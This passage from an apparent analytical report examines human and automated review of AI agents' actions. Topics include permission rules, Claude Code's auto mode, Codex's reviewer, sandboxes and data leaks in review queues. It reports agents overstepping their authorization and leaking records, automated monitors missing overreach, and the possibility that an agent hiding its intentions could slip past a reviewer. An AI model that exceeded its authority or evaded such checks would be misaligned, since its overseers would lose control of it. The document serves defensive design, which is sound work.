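Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of the agents' pull requests. The recovery that Vance and colleagues observed after a day without warnings gives this some support, but their participants still became less careful over three weeks, despite having every weekend off. Rotation may therefore slow habituation without preventing it. A new reviewer may also not know the project or the supplier well enough to notice what is odd about a request. Rotating people within a small group that shares this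 knowledge would reduce that problem.

Yu and colleagues also suggest having a second person check some of a reviewer's work after many approvals in a row. A long run of approvals is a reasonable trigger for a check but poor evidence of carelessness. If 5 requests in 1,000 are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves an average of 199 requests between refusals. Managers who criticized reviewers for long runs would encourage them to refuse a harmless request now and then to look attentive.

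The second person should judge the requests without seeing the first decision, since a recorded approval could influence the answer. Even then, a small audit will usually find no harmful approvals. In the earlier example, fewer than 3 of the 915 approved requests were harmful, so a random sample of 50 approvals has only about a one-in-seven chance of including one, and a clean result offers little reassurance. Auditors would learn more by concentrating on approvals that could do serious damage or that took only a second or two. They also need planted items, because they encounter harmful requests as rarely as the first reviewers do.

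## Asking people less often

Rotation and audits change who reviews a request, but every request still reaches a person. Companies can also send people fewer requests, mainly through standing rules, automated reviewers, sandboxes and limits on how many requests an agent may send. Each method changes who decides and introduces a different kind of mistake.

| Method | Who or what decides | New error |
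|---|---|---|
| Standing rule | The person who wrote the rule, before the action exists | The rule covers a case that its author did not foresee |
| Automated reviewer | A model separate from the agent | The model misjudges what the user wanted, and no person sees the request |
| Sandbox | Whoever sets the boundary | The agent does harm inside the boundary or through a permitted exit |
| Request limit | The reviewer, but only for requests that get through | Legitimate work waits or stops |

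### Standing rules

A company could let its invoice agent email summaries to the auditor, forbid it to change supplier records, and require it to ask before making any payment. Software applies these rules the same way to the hundredth email as to the first, so habituation doesn't affect them. But people write the rules before seeing the emails, and a rule that checks only the recipient will let through an email that contains raw invoice rows.

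People often write very broad rules. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking. Many of these rules allow any program in a general-purpose programming language, so in practice they permit almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among a "sizable minority" of people using Codex inside OpenAI. Weng's list of trusted tools had a similar weakness, because trusting a whole tool means trusting everything it can do.

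A rule also needs software to enforce it. Developers often write security rules in plain language in a file that the agent reads, but the agent may misread or ignore them. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares such rules with Claude Code's built-in permission controls. An automated count matched only 16.6% of the rules to a control, and checks by human annotators suggest the true share is lower. For example, no permission setting can enforce "never commit secrets", because the settings do not inspect file contents.

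### A test of user-written rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people without a software background are better protected when they write their own rules. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were required for the day's tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

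The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model had allowed eight actions in advance, and participants decided on the other ten. The third group chose in advance "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. All other actions ran automatically.

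| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimated that the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead in all three groups.

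The rules did badly mainly because most of them still left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". That choice was reasonable, because they could not have known in advance that "never" would block no legitimate actions.

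It is harder to explain why people in this group approved so much more when asked. They saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them, so their prompts are not fully comparable with the other groups'. But this cannot account for the overall result, because about 60% of all overreach actions ran, even with those blocked by "never" rules included in the total. The smaller number of prompts is not a good explanation either, since the automated-review group had about as many and approved less. Perhaps writing rules made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk, much as warnings in HAT-Lab raised some people's trust. Yan did not ask participants for their reasons, so this is a guess.

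Stated preferences were also a poor guide to later decisions. Before the simulated day, participants said how the assistant should handle several example actions. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" for an action that a rule later sent to them for a decision. They approved the action in 24 of them.

The study has several limitations:

- **What counts as a failure.** Overreach here means anything outside the assigned tasks. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked about calling the airport to confirm a flight agreed to it, and they may simply have wanted the call. The blocking rates therefore show how well each design kept the assistant to its tasks, not how much harm it prevented.
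- **What automated review did.** The model could not refuse anything, and it sent all seven overreach actions to the participant. The study therefore does not test a reviewer that blocks actions itself.
- **Assignment.** Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group only. Among the participants assigned at random, the differences were slightly larger, but only 16 of them had written rules.
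- **Setting.** The session took about 11 minutes, and no real money or data was at stake.

The rules cut prompts by about 40% compared with approving each action, but they did not reliably save time. Yan expects them to save time over longer use, because people write the rules once and benefit every day. The study did not test that or narrower rules. Yan suggests that a product could detect repeated approvals of messages to one recipient and offer a rule for that recipient alone, which the user would have to confirm.

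Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, despite the difference in blocking.

### Predicting what a person would allow

If people struggle to write rules, software could try to learn their preferences from their earlier choices. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should share in imagined situations. They then built a system that predicts each person's choices from that person's earlier answers and those of similar people.

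The system predicted 85.1% of choices correctly. Its accuracy was 66.9% without any of the person's earlier decisions, and examples from one to four earlier requests raised this by 10.8%. Accuracy reached 94.4% when the system predicted only if it was confident, but it made no prediction for some of the data. A person would still need to decide those cases, so raising accuracy this way means prompting people more often.

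An error rate of about 15% may be acceptable for a restaurant preference but not for medical records, and an overall accuracy figure combines errors of both kinds. Wu and colleagues found that participants often granted too much or too little access, and a system that learned to predict their choices accurately would repeat those mistakes. It is also unclear which of people's answers the software should learn from, since Yan found that they approved actions they had earlier ruled out.

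### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer judges each action as it comes up, so nobody has to foresee it. Claude Code's version is called auto mode. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan as of 12 November 2026. As Anthropic described it in March, auto mode works in four steps:

1. Tools that only read, and edits inside the project folder, run without a check.
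2. For other actions, a language model makes a quick decision to allow or block, leaning towards blocking.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the model reconsiders the action with more careful reasoning and may allow it after all.
4. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

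The reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's narration or the results its tools return. As with trusted rendering, an agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision with arguments the reviewer never sees. This restriction also shields the reviewer from most instructions planted in web pages and documents. But the reviewer sometimes can't tell where a detail came from, such as whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

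Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | Error | Quick decision alone | Both decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Harmful action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Harmful action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second decision removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday use and also the least certain. It represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

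Even so, these rates compare well with people's. Suppose again that 5 requests in 1,000 are harmful. At the published rates, auto mode would block about 4 harmful requests and 4 harmless ones. The reviewer with a conventional prompt in the earlier example stopped about 2 harmful requests and 83 harmless ones. The comparison is rough because the rates come from different sets of requests, but the difference in false alarms is very large.

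Anthropic also ran auto mode on the dangerous commands from its test with 1,053 professional testers. Auto mode blocked 89% of them, compared with the testers' 13.6%. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. Someone who checks every command carefully would add more than these testers did, and Anthropic said in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for them.

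Data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An independent stress test cited by Yan found that auto mode misses some actions that go beyond what the user authorized.

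OpenAI's Codex combines an automated reviewer with a sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from inside the company. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them. With manual approval, the other 720 would each have interrupted someone. The automated reviewer instead approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so only three actions reached a person.

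In artificial tests, OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of overreach cases and 99.3% of selected prompt-injection cases. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no guarantee, and that an agent deliberately hiding its intentions could send a request that looks harmless. An automated reviewer can also make the same mistake at every company that uses it, whereas human reviewers tend to miss different things.

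### Sandboxes

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that lets an agent change files only in chosen folders and connect only to approved servers. Without the network boundary, a hijacked agent could send private files to an outsider. Without the file boundary, it could alter the system around it to regain network access. The user receives a permission request only when the agent tries to cross one of these boundaries.

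The operating system enforces these limits regardless of what the agent says or how tired the user is. But an agent confined to one folder can still ruin everything in that folder, and an approved server may be able to pass data on. Anthropic reports that many of its most surprising security failures involved containment. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), the company revised its designs after failures at trust boundaries and along permitted routes out of the sandbox.

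Sandboxes suit coding better than work whose purpose is to affect the outside world. A coding agent can build and test a program in isolation before anyone else uses it, but an invoice agent has to send real emails and make real payments. The company can still limit the agent's access, for instance to one folder of invoices, and keep the bank password outside the sandbox. A payment to a new supplier would still need approval.

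### Limits on requests

Login systems faced floods of approval requests before AI agents did. Many companies ask employees to confirm a login by tapping "approve" on their phone. An attacker with a stolen password can trigger these requests repeatedly until the employee accepts one. Uber gave this explanation for a breach in September 2022.

One response is to limit the number of requests. Another is number matching, in which the login screen shows a short number and the employee types it into the phone. Employees who did not start the login don't see the number, so they cannot approve the request by reflex. Microsoft began requiring number matching for login requests in its Authenticator app in May 2023.

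Number matching would be less useful for agents. An employee knows whether they are logging in, so a request they don't expect is always wrong. A reviewer expects requests from an agent at any time and did not start the action, so copying a number would only show that they had looked at the screen. A better check might be to have the reviewer enter a detail that matters, such as the last four digits of Northfield Paper's account number from the company's supplier records. This would check the payment as well as slow the reviewer down, but it would take too long for routine requests. None of the agent studies described here tested it.

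Limits on the number of requests carry over more directly, though they only partly stopped flooding in the simulations by Kodathala and colleagues. The limits must account for how many agents share a reviewer. If ten agents may each send 20 requests an hour, 200 could arrive, more than the roughly 109 that one person could handle with the ledger. A limit on the whole queue prevents this, but one faulty agent could then use up the allowance, so each agent also needs its own share.

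A simple limit on requests ignores how important each one is, so once an agent reaches it, an urgent payment waits along with everything else. Limits on refused actions avoid much of this problem because they apply only when something already looks wrong. Claude Code and Codex stop an agent after repeated refusals. If no person is available to take over, Claude Code ends the run.

### Which decisions practitioners want to keep

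All four methods leave some decisions to people, so a company has to choose which decisions those are. Salerno and colleagues interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, who were fairly comfortable granting limited, low-risk access. They were much more reluctant about sensitive data, special privileges, destructive actions and anything outside the task they had set. Their decisions also depended on how well they knew the agent and where it was running.

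A fixed list of dangerous commands captures only part of an action's risk, because the same deletion may be routine on a test machine and disastrous on a live one. Practitioners mostly understood agents through visible evidence such as outputs and logs, and were less sure how agents used data out of view. They may therefore worry too little about actions that leave no visible trace.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems show whether an action is reversible and separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. They also recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, an agent may respond to a refusal with a slight variation that the reviewer has to refuse too. The participants described their own behaviour, and the researchers recruited interviewees partly through their professional network, so the results are better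 evidence of what practitioners care about than of how carefully they check.

### Fewer and weightier decisions

Some security leaders want people to stop reviewing individual actions. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's chief operating officer called human review too slow for much of the defence against attacks by AI agents. *The Authority Gap*, from the security professionals' association ASIS International, argues that people should audit the rules and safeguards that govern agents instead of single transactions. Claude Code users are more willing to reject plans than permission prompts, which gives this position some support.

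Others warn that people who decide less often will decide worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* connects the loss of awareness described earlier to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: as a machine takes over more of the work, its operator also loses the skill needed to step in. The paper adds that developers may use people's responses to train later models, so careless approvals could teach those models bad habits.

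Another objection to asking people less often concerns responsibility. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, criticizes OpenAI for treating the user as the person responsible for an agent's safety. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the work, effective oversight requires a person to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, have control over it, and intervene in time. A person who sees only a few major decisions may be unable to do the first two. It would be unfair for a company to remove most of the prompts and still blame that person for what the agent does without asking.

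Experiments suggest that the timing and type of a decision matter more than the number of decisions. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents that operate websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not help people correct such actions to the same extent once they appeared on the screen. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognized that their judgment was needed at that moment.

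*When Should Users Check?* (2025) shows that asking too rarely can also waste time. In an experiment with 48 people, confirmation at points during a long task reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. This is probably because an early mistake affects the later steps, so finding it at the end means redoing more work.

Experienced users seem to change how they supervise agents rather than stop supervising them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic data showing that these users both approve actions automatically and interrupt agents more often. This is encouraging, but the number of interruptions does not show whether people stopped the right actions.

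The case for removing routine prompts is stronger than the case for keeping them. The testers who approved 86% of dangerous commands saw a prompt for each one, so frequent prompts had not kept them alert. The warning about lost skill still deserves attention, although much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation. Its supporters propose well-placed pauses, displays that help people catch up with what the agent has done, and work arrangements that preserve expertise, rather than more prompts. For example, an accounts team could let software handle routine emails but decide on new suppliers itself, and reconcile some invoices by hand each month so that its members can still recognize a wrong one.

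## Protecting confidential data in review messages and queues

The decisions a company leaves to people, such as approving unusual payments and new suppliers, often involve its most sensitive records. Each review request copies part of a record out of the agent's workspace, and the copy may reach people who lack access to the original. Data can therefore leak even when the reviewer makes the right decision.

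No published study appears to have measured how often agents' review queues leak data. The evidence comes from comparable systems, mainly messages between agents, agents' outgoing email and chat, and customer support.

### The path of one record

Suppose the invoice agent requests approval to pay a freelance translator 1,840 euros. The translator's supplier record contains a bank account number, a tax number, a home address and a note that illness delayed the last invoice. If the agent pastes the whole record into its request, the data can spread widely.

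| Where the data goes | Who gains access | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's workspace | The agent, its tools and the people who administer them | Give the agent only the fields its task requires |
| Review item | Everyone who can open the queue | Assign items to named reviewers and hide unneeded fields |
| Notification | Anyone who can see the reviewer's screen, and the company that delivers the notification | Send only an item number and a risk level |
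| Chat or email copy | Everyone in the channel or on the mailing list, often including people who join later | Keep record contents out of messages and restrict where messages can go |
| Attachment | Anyone who receives or downloads the file | Display the file on the review page instead of attaching it |
| Log | Administrators, auditors and sometimes an outside logging service | Replace sensitive values with placeholders and restrict access |
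| Archive | Whoever manages the backups, possibly years later | Delete on a fixed date, including from backups |

Limiting what the agent receives has the widest effect, because data that never enters the workspace cannot appear in a later copy.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists network egress (data leaving a network) among the actions that merit human approval, but some chat and email programs automatically load linked content, which can send data to an outside server before anyone clicks. Review messages should therefore be plain text, load no remote content and go only to approved destinations. The software that sends the messages must enforce these rules, because a hijacked agent could ignore them.

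The Australian agency wrote its guidance with five others from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The six agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This would avoid much of the problem but rule out a lot of ordinary accounting work.

### What agents include in their messages

A request for review resembles a message between agents. Both hand over work inside an organisation, and in both the agent may include extra context to be helpful. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a harmless appointment confirmation but had passed the patient's complete medical record to another agent.

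One study tested agents on 1,000 scenarios from health care, finance, law and business. Each scenario specified which sensitive fields the task required, and sharing any other sensitive field counted as a leak. When several agents worked together, the final output leaked data in 27.2% of runs, and messages between agents leaked data in 68.8%. Data leaked somewhere in 68.9% of runs, so a person who checked only the final outputs would have missed about three in five of the leaking runs.

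These figures come from older models such as GPT-4o and include unnecessary sharing inside the system, even if no outsider saw the data. El Yagoubi and colleagues also built tools to monitor logs and files, but their main results cover only outputs, messages between agents and shared memory.

Newer models also share too much. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, on 389 tasks in working email, chat and calendar software. It compared the agents' normal behaviour with their behaviour under a general privacy instruction and under three versions of an automatic check. A separate model performed the check by reading each outgoing message and then letting it pass, replacing specific details with more general ones, or blocking it.

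| Protection | Tasks in which the final action disclosed protected data | Helpfulness (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 2.60 |
| Privacy instruction to the agent | 43.0% | 2.64 |
| Check for other people's identifying details | 26.5% | 2.55 |
| Check for facts the task does not require | 19.7% | 2.59 |
| Check whether this recipient should get this fact for this purpose | 17.8% | 2.59 |

The instruction had little effect. The results also suggest that hiding names and numbers is not enough, because whether a fact is sensitive depends on who receives it and why. The translator's tax number may be appropriate in a tax return but not in a team chat.

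A company could run the same kind of check on review items, but Wang and Zhang tested it only on the agents' final actions. They used language models to judge both leaks and helpfulness. Even with the best check, more than one task in six ended in a leak. The checking model also has to read everything, so if an outside company runs it, that company gains access to the data.

### Enough evidence without the whole record

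Reviewers in the ledger study approved fewer harmful requests when the screen showed more evidence, but each extra detail can expose more confidential data. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes the same conflict in agents' activity records, where a full record may reveal sensitive data and a short summary may omit what someone needs to challenge a decision. The paper recommends separate views for different roles, all linked to the same action identifier and source record.

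For approval screens, a reasonable starting rule is to show every value the action will use and hide the rest of the record. For the translator's payment, the reviewer's phone would display only "Item 2207, high risk". The reviewer would then open the review page from a saved bookmark and sign in. The notification needs no link, which also makes it harder for a forged one to lead the reviewer to a false page. The page would look like this:

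| Field | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay one invoice |
| Payee | The translator's name |
| Amount | 1,840 euros |
| Bank account | The full number, and a note that it matches the supplier record |
| Invoice | The invoice number, with a button to open the document |
| Tax number, home address, notes | Hidden because the payment does not use them |
| Agent's explanation, not verified | Closed until the reviewer opens it |

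The account number appears in full because two accounts can share the same last four digits. The page lists the names of the hidden fields so that the reviewer can ask to see one by giving a reason, which the system records. The agent's explanation also needs a privacy check, because it could repeat the note about the illness.

The rule is harder to apply when the agent tries to send the confidential data itself. Suppose the misled invoice agent tries to email raw invoice rows to the auditor. The reviewer needs to know that the rows contain, for example, 212 bank account numbers, but doesn't need to read them. Trusted software could replace each number with a placeholder in the review message and show the total. If the software also changes the email, the reviewer must see the changed version, because otherwise the software would send something the reviewer had not approved.

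Replacing confidential details with placeholders can preserve some of a record's value. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) replaced names, email addresses and similar details in agents' conversations with labels for the type of data. A tool for identifying which agent had written each passage performed almost as well afterwards, with a small drop in two of nine settings. But identifying an author depends much less on the hidden details than judging a payment does. In the tests by Kodathala and colleagues, unexplained placeholders led language models to refuse harmless requests. A placeholder should therefore indicate what it replaces and that trusted software inserted it.

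The software may also miss sensitive data or label it wrongly, so reviewers sometimes need to open part of the original. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving reviewers a structured summary of each handoff between agents, so that they don't have to inspect the underlying data. It also recommends asking reviewers to reconstruct finished work and measuring how accurately they do so. To find out whether it has hidden too much, a company could run this test with and without the hidden fields and compare the unsafe approval rates, though no study described here has done so.

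### Careless, coerced and bribed insiders

Hiding fields also limits what a reviewer can leak. Security agencies define an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources. *Secure your team*, a guide from New Zealand's security intelligence service (NZSIS), arranges insiders by intent, from people who are tricked or careless, through those who act under threat or for payment, to those who set out to do harm. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, adds that outside criminals often recruit insiders and that contractors can pose the same risks as employees.

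| Kind of insider | Example in a review channel | Controls that help |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | A reviewer emails a record to a personal account to finish work at home | Messages without record contents, approved destinations, a safe way to work remotely |
| Coerced | Someone threatens a reviewer to obtain an approval | A second approver, a confidential way to report threats |
| Bribed | An outsider pays a reviewer to copy records | Narrow access, checks on who opens what |
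| Deliberate | A person takes the job in order to misuse the access | Checks before hiring, narrow access, separation of duties |

According to NZSIS, insider acts are more often unintentional than deliberate. If this also holds for people who review agents, simple measures such as leaving confidential content out of notifications may prevent more leaks than elaborate efforts to detect malicious reviewers. The agency also recommends confidential, non-punitive reporting. A reviewer who expects punishment may hide a misdirected message until it is too late to limit the damage.

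Having caught no insiders is weak evidence that a company has none. CREST, a British research centre for security threats, points out that the number of known insider cases mainly reflects an organisation's ability to detect them. The most capable insiders may stay hidden for years.

None of this guidance covers people who review AI agents. CISA updated its longer insider threat guide in September 2026, but according to Infosecurity Magazine, the new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people, not AI's wider role in insider incidents. The advice makes sense for review queues, because reviewers are insiders with access to valuable data, but nobody has tested how well it works there.

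### Bribed support staff at Coinbase

Outsiders may bribe people whose jobs give them access to confidential records. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase (2025) reported to the US financial regulator that on 11 May an unknown person had emailed to demand money for not publishing customer data. The sender appeared to have paid several support workers outside the United States to collect data from systems they were allowed to use. Coinbase's public statement, *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), described these workers as "bribed and recruited".

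The stolen data included names, contact details, account balances, transaction histories and images of identity documents. Coinbase had masked bank account numbers and all but the last four digits of social security numbers. The support workers had no access to passwords or customer funds.

These restrictions limited the damage, but the data could still do harm. Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach*, a letter to customers, explained that attackers use such details to seem credible and persuade people to move their own money. The company promised to reimburse eligible customers who had been tricked this way, and its preliminary estimate put the cost of the whole incident at $180 million to $400 million. Fortune (2025), drawing on the company's disclosure, reported the same range and the company's refusal to pay the $20 million demand.

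The filing also shows that monitoring caught individual staff but did not prevent the theft. In the months before the email arrived, Coinbase had detected staff opening data without a business need and had dismissed them. It concluded only after receiving the email that these incidents were part of a single campaign that had successfully taken data.

Coinbase had an interest in describing its response favourably. White, who writes an independent newsletter, noted that security researchers had warned for months about scammers who seemed to have private Coinbase data. White also cited reports that the support workers earned less than $5,000 a year. Low pay may make a bribe more tempting, but it may not be why these workers accepted one.

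The case is a useful comparison because people who review an AI agent's actions may have similar access to many people's records. It did not involve approvals of an agent's actions, so it cannot be used to estimate how often reviewers leak data. Requiring a second person to approve payments would not have stopped the theft, since the workers only had to read and copy data.

### Least privilege and separation of duties

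Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. In a review queue, a reviewer can open assigned items but cannot browse or search items assigned to others. The queue also hides fields within an item that the reviewer does not need. These limits help protect against carelessness, bribery and stolen passwords, and they do not depend on detecting bad intentions.

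The Coinbase case supports least privilege but also shows that a job may legitimately require a lot of data. A reviewer who handles 100 payments a day will see 100 account numbers, even if their access to each record is narrow. Splitting the work among more people reduces what each one sees but increases the number of people an attacker could bribe.

Separation of duties divides a task so that no one person can complete a harmful version of it. For example, the person who adds a supplier should not also approve the supplier's first payment, and reviewers should not set the rules for which requests need review. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend similar divisions among agents, such as separate roles for reading data and taking action. Coinbase separated duties by keeping customer funds beyond the reach of support staff, which prevented those workers from stealing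 funds directly but not from copying data.

### Two-person approval

Two-person approval helps most against a coerced or dishonest reviewer, because an outsider has to control two people. It can also catch honest mistakes, but only if the approvers make different ones.

The conventional-prompt group in the ledger study had an unsafe approval rate of 55%. If two such reviewers made independent mistakes, both would approve

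0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 30%

of harmful requests. But suppose that in 40 of every 100 harmful requests, the display hides the problem so well that everyone approves. To reach 55% overall, a reviewer would have to approve 15 of the other 60, or a quarter of them. With two reviewers, the expected number of harmful approvals is

40 + 60 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 44.

The second approver would then prevent about 11 approvals instead of 25. If the display caused every mistake, a second approver who saw the same display would prevent none.

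A second approval also has drawbacks. Each reviewer in the same group approved 91.7% of harmless requests, so two independent reviewers would both approve only about 84%. The company would pay for more review time, and another person would see the confidential record.

The second approver should therefore check something different from the first. For the translator's payment, one person could compare the invoice with the delivered translation, and the other could compare the account number with the supplier record. Neither would need to see everything or know the other's decision. This would make a shared mistake less likely if the agent cannot edit both sources.

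Public descriptions of agent systems rarely mention whether whoever or whatever checks the result is independent. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources. Of these, 37 clearly showed records for monitoring agents, but only four clearly showed an independent checker. The sample was not representative, and a product may have safeguards that its documents do not describe. The finding is therefore better evidence that buyers cannot easily check for independent review than that the products lack it.

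### Access logs and retention limits

An access log shows who opened each record and when. Suspicious access is easier to spot in a review queue because each access should correspond to an assigned item. Software can flag a reviewer who opens a record unrelated to their assigned items, or who opens far more records than colleagues doing the same work. But the log cannot show what a reviewer did with the information afterward, and the Coinbase case suggests that someone must also look for connections between incidents.

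Agents should not be able to alter these logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend denying agents permission to write to logs and holding any request to delete audit records until a person approves it. A reviewer whose own access is under investigation should not approve such a request.

Logs of an agent's activity can also accumulate a large amount of confidential data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends recording an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including rejected plans. Such a log may contain data that the review page hides, so it needs its own access limits. Most administrators who check whether a system is running do not need to read the log's contents.

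Redaction can also help protect private working methods, such as formulas and thresholds. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) rewrote agents' activity records to conceal these methods while keeping the evidence needed for an audit. On its measure of how much of a private skill others could recover, the original records scored between 44.7% and 67.1%, while the rewritten ones scored below the level reached with no access to the skill. The tests covered companies' working methods, not personal data, but a review log can reveal methods too, such as the amount above which a payment needs approval.

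Investigators also need to know that a redaction took place. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) recommends recording each redaction and using append-only logs, so that they can distinguish missing contents from an event that nobody logged.

Retention limits reduce how much one leak can expose. A queue that receives 200 items a day accumulates 50,000 in a year of 250 working days, but it never holds more than about 6,000 if the company deletes each item after 30 working days. The limit has to cover notifications, chat copies, exports and backups as well as the queue. It must also apply when a company stops using an agent. Australian government guidance calls for the secure decommissioning of an agent's data, memory and system logs, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*.

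Deleting everything quickly would remove evidence that auditors need. An auditor can check a signed approval only against the details of the action it covered, so the company has to keep those details for as long as someone might dispute the payment. It can delete the rest much sooner. In the translator's case, the company would keep the payee, amount, account number, invoice and signatures, and delete the agent's explanation and any copies of the home address or the note about illness. The company still needs to keep access narrow, because a deletion deadline does not stop a bribed reviewer from copying data on the first day.
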